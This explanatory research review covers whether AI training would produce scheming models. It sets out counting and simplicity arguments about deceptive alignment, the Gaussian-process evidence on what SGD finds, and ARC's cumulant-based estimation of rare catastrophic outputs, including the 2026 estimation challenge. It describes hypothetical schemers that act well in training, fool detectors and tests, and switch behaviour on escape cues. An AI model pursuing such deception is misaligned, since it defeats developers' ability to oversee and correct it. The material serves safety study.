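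A deceived supervisor is a harder case, because its labels are consistently wrong on the inputs that matter. If every piece of code with a well-hidden flaw gets the label "safe", the labels contain no correct signal for the student to amplify. Burns and colleagues hope that the student has already learned to recognize flawed code in pretraining, so that weak labels only need to bring out this ability. The limit that Medvedev and colleagues proved doesn't rule this out, since it doesn't cover students whose last layer is already pretrained. But the experiments with language models may overstate how easily this works, because the pretraining data probably included similar questions and human answers. Nobody will have written down the answers to questions that only a superhuman model can solve. In a partial check on images, students pretrained without class labels still did much better than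 their weak supervisor.

The students in the solvable models only minimize their loss on the labels, so these analyses don't cover the possibility, raised by UK AISI, that a model chooses where to fail.

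## What wide-network priors say about scheming models

A model that chose where to fail would first have to behave well in training. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a schemer if it does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a model must understand that it is in training, have goals that extend beyond the current training episode, and expect good behaviour to serve those goals, for instance by keeping training from changing them. Because a schemer also behaves well on tests of its motives, developers may be unable to tell it from a model with good motives.

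The main reason to expect schemers is a counting argument. A sincere model behaves well because its goals match what the developer rewards, and few goals do. But a model with almost any ambitious long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins or making paperclips, might behave well until it was free to pursue that goal. Many more schemers than sincere models would therefore fit the training data, so training may produce a schemer. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and is trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

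Counting the models that fit the training data doesn't by itself give a probability, because training may not reach them all equally often. Infinite-width theory gives one possible set of probabilities for these models.

### Functions before training

A network with random weights computes some function, and many different settings of the weights compute the same one. Let P(f) be the probability that a random draw of the weights gives the function f. For a very wide network, the Gaussian process described earlier approximates this prior without any sampling of weights. Conditioning on the training data S removes every function that gets a training example wrong and rescales the rest:

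P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of the functions that fit. If three functions fit and have prior probabilities of 0.008, 0.001 and 0.001, their probabilities after conditioning are 80%, 10% and 10%. Counting them equally would give each a third.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) proposed that the prior is concentrated on simple functions, which would explain why networks with more weights than training examples still do well on new data. That explanation works only if gradient descent finds each function about as often as the prior conditioned on the training data predicts.

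### The comparison with gradient descent

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues measured both probabilities in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd from even MNIST digits. They used 10,000 training images, stopped as soon as the network classified all of them correctly, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They treated this list of 100 answers as the function, so about 10³⁰ functions were consistent with the training data. They trained the network a million times from different random weights and counted how often each list appeared. They also drew a million lists from the conditioned Gaussian process, which involves no gradient descent.

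The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample, and each function's probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. If every function that fits the training data were equally likely, a typical one would get half the test images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ would make three errors or fewer.

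Correlations were also strong, though often looser, for convolutional networks trained on photographs of clothing, a recurrent network trained on film reviews, a small radar dataset, and several variants of gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the bias toward functions that generalize is already present in the random network, and that gradient descent adds smaller effects.

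Those effects are not always small. With Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The prior doesn't depend on batch size, so it can't explain this difference. The match between Gaussian-process draws and training runs was also much weaker when 20% of the training labels were randomized. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the draws but only 24.3% of the training runs, and the test errors were 5.8% and 13.4%, respectively. Human ratings of AI answers also contain errors, so the closer match on clean digit labels may not carry over to models trained on those ratings.

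### From digits to deception

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger used these results in an argument about schemers. He asked whether training is path-dependent, meaning that early accidents can determine which model a run produces. If it isn't, similar runs end in essentially the same model, which one can predict from general biases such as simplicity. He cited the work of Mingard's group, along with grokking, as evidence against path dependence, and leaned slightly towards thinking that training is not path-dependent. This meets the standard set out at the start for a use in alignment, because an argument about a particular risk relied on the result.

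Hubinger then compared a schemer with a sincere model, whose goal is exactly its developers' objective. Both need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan. The sincere model's weights must also specify the developers' whole objective, which may be complicated. The schemer's weights need only specify a simple goal, such as getting gold coins, because it can work out what the developers want while it runs. The schemer thus has the shorter description, and its advantage grows with the complexity of the developers' objective.

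The schemer needs more computation, however, because it has to reason from its own goal to the behaviour that its developers reward. Hubinger doubted that this would protect developers. In one set of translation models, the smallest models that fitted the training data had the worst test loss, which suggests that forcing networks to use less computation makes them generalize badly. He expected deceptive models by default but could not say how strongly training favours them. Modest changes to training might overcome a bias of 10 bits, a factor of about 1,000, but a bias of 10,000 bits would require fundamentally different methods.

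Carlsmith weighs the same considerations differently. Any capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty and human values, so a schemer is simpler only in not having to direct its motives at them. He guesses that the extra reasoning a schemer must do substantially outweighs this advantage. He also considers the case where training is path-dependent. Schemer-like goals may be so common that one lies close to whatever goal the model has when it begins to understand its situation. For example, training could turn a goal of getting gold coins in this episode into one of getting them for ever. But earlier training should also have brought the model close to the intended goal, and gradient descent can produce a schemer this way only if each small step towards scheming improves performance.

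Neither of them calculated the prior probability of a schemer. Hubinger used the experiments on digits as evidence that such a calculation would be informative.

### What to count

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that the counting argument for scheming would also prove that neural networks can't generalize. Their example was a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so nearly all the functions that fit the 992 are wrong almost everywhere else. Yet trained networks do generalize. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new images, and found them close in weight space to networks that do generalize. Belrose and Pope concluded that no one should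 treat all models that fit the training data as equally likely, and put the probability that future AI systems will scheme spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The results of Mingard and colleagues support this objection to counting functions, since treating all functions as equally likely would be wrong by about 25 orders of magnitude. Hubinger replied that he had never meant to count functions. He said a sound argument would count programs or settings of a network's weights, but he thought nobody understands the weights well enough to do so. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, added that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent, because a simple specification leaves more of the weights free to take any value.

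A toy calculation illustrates the equivalence. Suppose a network's weights total 100 bits and a sincere model fixes 30 of them, leaving 2⁷⁰ settings. A schemer fixes 25 bits for its deceptive planning and 15 for its particular goal, leaving 2⁶⁰ settings, so any one schemer is about 1,000 times less likely than the sincere model. But 15 bits allow 2¹⁵ different goals, so schemers together have 2⁷⁵ settings and are 32 times as likely as the sincere model. If the planning took 35 bits instead, the sincere model would be 32 times as likely. The number of possible goals cancels out, and the comparison depends only on whether deceptive planning takes more bits than the intended goal. Byrnes argues that the number of bits planning takes is mostly irrelevant for a powerful AI, since anyone who discusses such a system has already assumed that it can plan. No one has measured either number of bits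 in a real network.

Belrose answered that arguments about strings of bits concern an idealized learner that nobody can build, and that there is no reason to expect them to carry over to gradient descent. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes a more general point with a puzzle by Joseph Bertrand, who asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord, because the probability is 1/3 if one picks two random endpoints, 1/2 for a random point along a radius, and 1/4 for a random midpoint.

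One commenter replied that friendly systems would be a tiny fraction of powerful ones under almost any way of drawing a large transformer's weights, unless someone built very specific information into the draw. The post's author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. Training is also a selection process that can make rare outcomes common, so the fraction among random draws is weak evidence about what training produces.

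A video game experiment gives some support to this answer. An agent that had always found a coin at the right edge of the level learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training episodes corrected this, although many strange strategies also fitted those episodes. But the agent was far too simple to scheme, and a schemer would have collected the coin in every episode.

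### Smooth functions and subtle cues

Belrose also thinks the Gaussian process prior itself counts against scheming. Under weak assumptions, this prior favours functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a small sign that it could now escape.

The formula for a Gaussian pair shows roughly how strong the effect is. Suppose that the outputs on a training input and a new input have variance 1 and covariance c, and that training fixes the first output at 1, which represents good behaviour. The second output then has mean c and variance 1 − c². The probability that it is negative, which represents bad behaviour, is 28% for c = 0.5, 2% for c = 0.9 and about one in a trillion for c = 0.99. If the escape cue is a small change to a familiar prompt, c is close to 1 and a sudden change of behaviour is extremely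 unlikely under the prior.

But this kernel measures similarity with random features, and training changes the features of a real network, so cues that are tiny in the raw text may be large in a trained model's internal activity. For example, "guilty" and "not guilty" differ by one short word, but a language model has to respond to them in opposite ways. The backdoors described earlier also show that models can learn abrupt responses to short triggers, although the training data rewarded those responses.

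### How far the evidence reaches

The experiments of Mingard and colleagues can't distinguish a schemer from a sincere model, because they define a function by its answers on test images similar to the training images, where both models would answer alike. The two would differ on inputs that offer a real chance to gain power, which the experiments didn't include. A tenfold difference between the probability that SGD finds a function and the function's Bayesian posterior probability is unimportant when good and bad generalization differ in probability by a factor of 10²⁵, but it could decide between two models with similar prior probabilities.

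The agreement might also weaken on harder tasks, because the Gaussian process leaves out learned features, which matter little on handwritten digits but much more on CIFAR-10. Surprisingly, although the tangent kernel is derived from gradient descent, it matched the real networks less well than the Gaussian process did. About a third of the training runs ended in functions that never appeared among draws from the tangent kernel. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the cause was the vanishingly small learning rate the kernel assumes.

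In 2026, a commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* doubted that simpler functions generally get more probability when random weights are scaled to produce the Gaussian process, and so doubted that this prior generalizes well in all cases. The commenter expected to be able to prove a generalization result for some priors with smaller weights, but had not published it. Another commenter defended singular learning theory, a different Bayesian approach based on the geometry of the loss, and expected Bayesian probabilities to govern much of what gradient descent does. Others stressed that Bayesian inference and gradient descent are different procedures.

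The first commenter also argued that the relevant measure of simplicity is the size of the circuit that computes a function, not the length of the shortest program for it. Using circuit size could reverse Hubinger's conclusion, because a schemer's extra reasoning makes its circuit larger even if its goal is short to write down. The theorem usually cited for the prior's simplicity bias doesn't settle the question, because it only gives an upper bound on a function's probability. Complicated functions can't be very probable, but some simple functions may be improbable too.

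The two language-model experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether training is path-dependent, and neither examined a model's goals. The random seed made little difference to when Howe's small transformers acquired induction heads, but which abilities Zhao and colleagues' retrained models acquired depended on chance.

Another limitation is that these priors describe networks with random weights, while scheming might arise during fine-tuning. In Carlsmith's scenario, developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it with human feedback. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so the relevant prior is the one left by pretraining. Some models became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, though a model that gave bad advice only about medicine would have fitted the same examples. A prior over random weights can't be used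 to predict which of the two a pretrained model will become.

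## Estimating a wide random network's output without running it

A prior over random weights describes the networks that training might produce, but a developer needs to know how often the particular model it has trained would do something catastrophic. Developers usually run a model on many inputs and count the failures. These tests will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose work on this problem UK AISI has helped to fund, wants to calculate such probabilities from the weights.

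### Why samples are not enough

Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, start from a simple training plan. A developer builds a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or harmless, for instance by having several strong language models investigate the output together. The developer searches for inputs that lead to catastrophic outputs and trains the model to avoid them. The plan has two main weaknesses. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, and even with a perfect detector, the training needs an estimate of how often catastrophes occur, which random samples can't provide when they are very rare.

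Knowing how the system works can greatly reduce the number of runs needed for the estimate. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but three million runs are enough to estimate the conditions separately and multiply the results. Multiplying relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

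Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) add in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that a highly intelligent system may not fall for tests designed to tempt it into undermining human control.

ARC's research relies on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives its average-case form: for any architecture and degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of that architecture. A mechanistic estimator works from the computation itself and never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, so it could not treat low loss on 100 random inputs as a reason to expect low average loss. Winer says ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". If the conjecture also holds for trained networks, someone who knew how two chess programs were trained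 could estimate how often one beats the other by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

### One neuron, then one layer

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested the principle on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain layered networks described at the start. Every layer has n neurons, the weights are Gaussian with variance 2/n, and each hidden neuron sets negative totals to zero (ReLU). The input is a list of n independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and estimates its average output over these random inputs. Most infinite-width theory instead averages over random weights for fixed inputs.

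The first step is exact. A first-layer neuron with weights w₁, …, wₙ has a Gaussian total h with mean 0 and variance σ² = w₁² + … + wₙ². Half the time h is negative and the neuron outputs zero. Its average output is

∫₀^∞ h · e^(−h²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)) dh = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ.

The calculation takes one pass over the weights. Sampling would need about 21,000 random inputs to reduce the typical error to 1%, because the standard deviation of the neuron's output is about 1.5 times its mean. This calculation is enough for a network with one hidden layer, since each final output is a weighted sum of such neurons.

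In the second hidden layer, a neuron's total is the sum of many outputs that are neither Gaussian nor quite independent. The total is still nearly Gaussian if the layer is wide, but its mean μ is usually not zero. If the total has standard deviation s and is positive with probability P, the neuron's average output is about Pμ + s·e^(−μ²/(2s²))/√(2π), which is 1.08 for μ = s = 1. The mean μ is easy to get from the averages in the layer below, but s depends on how the neurons in that layer vary together. A more accurate estimate also has to account for how far the total is from Gaussian.

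### Passing cumulants through the network

A layer's first-order cumulants are its neurons' means, and its second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of three neurons is the average product of their deviations from their means. All cumulants of order three or higher are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how the layer's distribution departs from a Gaussian.

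Cumulant propagation tracks the cumulants up to some order K. The input's variances are 1 and all its other cumulants are zero. The update at each weight matrix W is exact. The mean vector μ becomes Wμ, the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, and the order-k cumulant tensor is multiplied by W along each of its k indices.

The activation function φ is harder. Wu and colleagues expand it as a series of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when their input is Gaussian. The k-th coefficient, aₖ, is the average of φ's k-th derivative. For two jointly Gaussian totals the expansion gives

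Cov[φ(hᵢ), φ(hⱼ)] = Σₖ aₖ(i) aₖ(j) Cov[hᵢ, hⱼ]ᵏ / k!,

where k starts at 1. A more general formula includes the higher cumulants. The algorithm has to cut off the series after a few terms, and the error from doing so depends on whether i and j are different neurons.

At width 256, two different first-layer neurons typically have a correlation of about 1/√256, or 0.06, so the second term of the series is about 2% of the first. This ratio shrinks further as the network widens. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at every width. For a ReLU neuron, the first term gives a variance of 0.25σ² instead of the true 0.34σ², and widening the network doesn't reduce this error. The same problem occurs at higher orders whenever one neuron appears more than once in a cumulant.

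Wu and colleagues fixed this by also expanding powers of φ. The expansion of φ² gives the neuron's average squared output, which is σ²/2 in this example, and subtracting the squared mean leaves the correct 0.34σ². When K is odd, the algorithm tracks one extra number, which is the layer's total variance for K = 1. With both changes, the mean squared error falls as 1/n^K instead of leveling off as the network widens.

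Setting K = 3 takes a lot of computation, because a layer of 256 neurons has a table of about 17 million third-order cumulants, which the algorithm must multiply by the weight matrix three times. Wu and colleagues found a way to store the table as factors with about n² entries instead of n³, which reduces the running time by a factor of about n without changing the result.

### Results against sampling

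Sampling needs about 1/ε² inputs to reach a typical error of ε, and each input takes about n² operations, so the running time grows as n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the factored algorithm runs in time that grows only as n/ε² if ε is at most about 1/n. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. They expect the result to extend to other activation functions, and their experiments used ReLU.

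At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factored algorithm was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four hidden layers it was typically 10 to 100 times more efficient, and in some cases it reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With eight hidden layers and K = 4, it was less efficient than sampling. Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sample points more evenly than random sampling does, but it improved on plain sampling by a factor of 10 at most.

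The advantage was larger for rare events, which matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation with a threshold, so that a neuron outputs 1 if its total exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, and its average output is the probability of exceeding 3. With K = 3, the algorithm used about as many operations as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, its typical error was under 30% of the true probability. A batch of 5,695 samples would contain such an event only about 1% of the time and would otherwise give an estimate of zero. The algorithm beat every alternative until events were nearly as rare as 1 in 57 million. Beyond that, no method did much better than guessing zero. Fitting a Gaussian to sampled means and variances did worse than the algorithm, mostly because it ignored the higher cumulants.

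Depth is the algorithm's main weakness. Its squared error grew roughly as the number of layers to the power K, so doubling the depth at K = 3 makes the squared error about eight times larger, whereas sampling is equally accurate at any depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, since ARC made no serious attempt to optimize them for hardware.

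A developer can also train a network on the estimated loss instead of on samples. Wu and colleagues did this with a student network of width 8 that learned to imitate a random teacher of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect this is partly because the estimate's errors are systematic, whereas sampling errors differ from step to step and tend to cancel.

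The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tested the principle on random problems that don't involve networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, at estimating how many solutions a random logic formula has and what fraction of a sphere lies in all of several random half-spaces. For permanents, which are like determinants without the minus signs, its method still lags behind sampling.

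### The 2026 contest

In June 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to find better algorithms for the same kind of random network. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, though ARC expected the best possible algorithm to avoid it. An entry's score was its squared error on the last layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, with a floor so that very cheap, inaccurate entries couldn't win. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give the settings:

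| Round | Width | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | none |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

Improved forms of sampling did best in Phase 1. Doubling the input of a ReLU network of this kind doubles its output, so an estimator only has to average over the directions of the input. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) runs every network on the same 66,048 directions, chosen so that any polynomial of degree five or less has the same average over them as over all directions. Its squared error was 2.7 times lower than in the organizers' reference sampling run. Fast matrix multiplication also kept the entry to 64% of the budget, so its score was 4.2 times better than the reference's. The method uses the weights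 only to run the network, so ARC would not call it mechanistic.

According to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), four participants or teams independently built this complete set of directions. Using the Gaussian process kernel for infinitely wide networks to approximate the real ones, one of them proved that no fixed set of the same size with positive weights could do more than about 0.02% better. The organizers removed two entries with implausibly low errors from the top of the public leaderboard. The entry that then led had a squared error about one fifth that of the fixed directions, and by mid-August its author had not explained how it worked.

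*Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026), by the same participant, found that second-order cumulant propagation through 32 layers had 39 times the squared error of his sampling entry. Yet when he gave the algorithm the true means and covariances of one layer, its error on the next layer was smaller than the sampling entry's final error. The large error came from chaining the steps. Errors in the means accumulated, and errors in the covariances partly offset them, so replacing only the covariances with their true values made the final answer worse. Fitting 512 correction coefficients to the algorithm's errors on 40 training networks made it about eight times more accurate, but still less accurate than sampling.

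For Phase 2 the organizers made the networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods could compete, and the ranking changed. In September, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* reported a public leaderboard score about 200 times better than pure sampling, using third-order cumulants. The published factored algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the allowed computation. 504aldo's version, coded by the language model Claude, used a quarter of the allowed amount. It also approximated part of the fourth-order cumulants as a multiple of the covariances, with one fitted constant per layer. The entry ranked only about tenth, and the leaders, who had not published their methods, were slightly more accurate with about 60% as much computation.

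These results agree with a separate measurement in jamesrahenry's census, where sampling overtook the simpler cumulant methods at about 32 layers for width 256 but not before 48 layers for width 1,024.

Submissions closed on 17 October. Prizes depend on a final run on new networks, and the organizers don't seem to have published its results by early December. A separate $20,000 prize is for the best algorithmic idea. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favor mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

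### A stronger conjecture fails

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, so ARC can't just instruct an AI system to search for mechanistic estimators. Its researchers hoped they could instead ask for estimators that beat sampling by a small margin, which can be measured. After t units of computation, sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/t. The sum of these errors over all t is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total, which requires its squared error to shrink slightly faster than 1/t, for example as 1/(t(log t)²).

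Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (4 December 2026) that this is not always possible. They found estimators with a finite total squared error for several problems, including random logic formulas. An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample during a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, and ARC verified it in the proof-checking language Lean. The counterexample refutes a version of the conjecture that counts queries to random functions, and it implies that the main version, which counts computation, is very likely false.

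The result does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires a mechanistic estimator to do as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues call it a small setback for ARC's overall agenda, but a larger one for the hope of a simple formal substitute for "mechanistic". The proposed substitute was flawed anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often have a finite total without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues now consider the work, which took about a person-year, a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem.

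### From random to trained networks

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would update the estimator after each step of training, because training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, while the present algorithm relies on their being small. A layer of 10,000 neurons has more than 10¹¹ distinct third-order cumulants, so tracking all of them is impractical. ARC therefore wants to give the estimator "advice", extra information about which ones to track. The advice might take the form of a structured probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doubts this would work quite as stated, because a network could begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse. A short description of the weights would then be little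 help in working out what the network computes from them.

Winer describes a process in which developers would watch for structure as training adds it, turn it into advice, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. ARC expects that good estimates for the most capable models would expose deceptive alignment, or scheming, even if the model's behaviour looked harmless on every training input. People would not have to understand the calculation. Neyman and colleagues expect that the explanation of a network could be as large and as hard for a person to read as the network itself, and that an algorithm would use it to produce the estimate.

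This counts as a use for alignment by the standard set out at the start, because ARC built the method to estimate rare catastrophes and tested it on rare events. But those events were defined by arbitrary thresholds in random networks, which have no abilities or goals. There is little evidence from trained networks. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Fischer and others, who used second-order cumulants to train small models on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. Hilton, Christiano and Wu say that good estimators are hard to design even for tiny trained networks.

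The algorithm also needs an exact description of the input distribution, and nobody has one for the messages people send to a chatbot. Winer lists a way to handle such data among the things still missing, along with a precise definition of the behaviour that developers should reward.

Henry's experiments suggest a further difficulty, although they concern random networks. If errors in different layers offset one another, advice that corrects one quantity could make the final estimate worse. Training against the estimate also favours any weights for which the estimate is too low, whether or not the model is safe. Winer therefore asks for an estimator that is robust to this pressure. He also notes that studying one neuron at a time would not reveal deceptive alignment, which depends on how the parts interact. He wants to break a network into simple, independent parts, so that they can't combine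 to produce a bad outcome.

Finally, the method may need information that only the developer has. Wu and colleagues think that estimators for trained networks will probably need a record of the training run, and that estimators for networks an adversary has chosen will need information about how the adversary chose them. A company could keep such a record for its own models, but an outside auditor would rarely have one.
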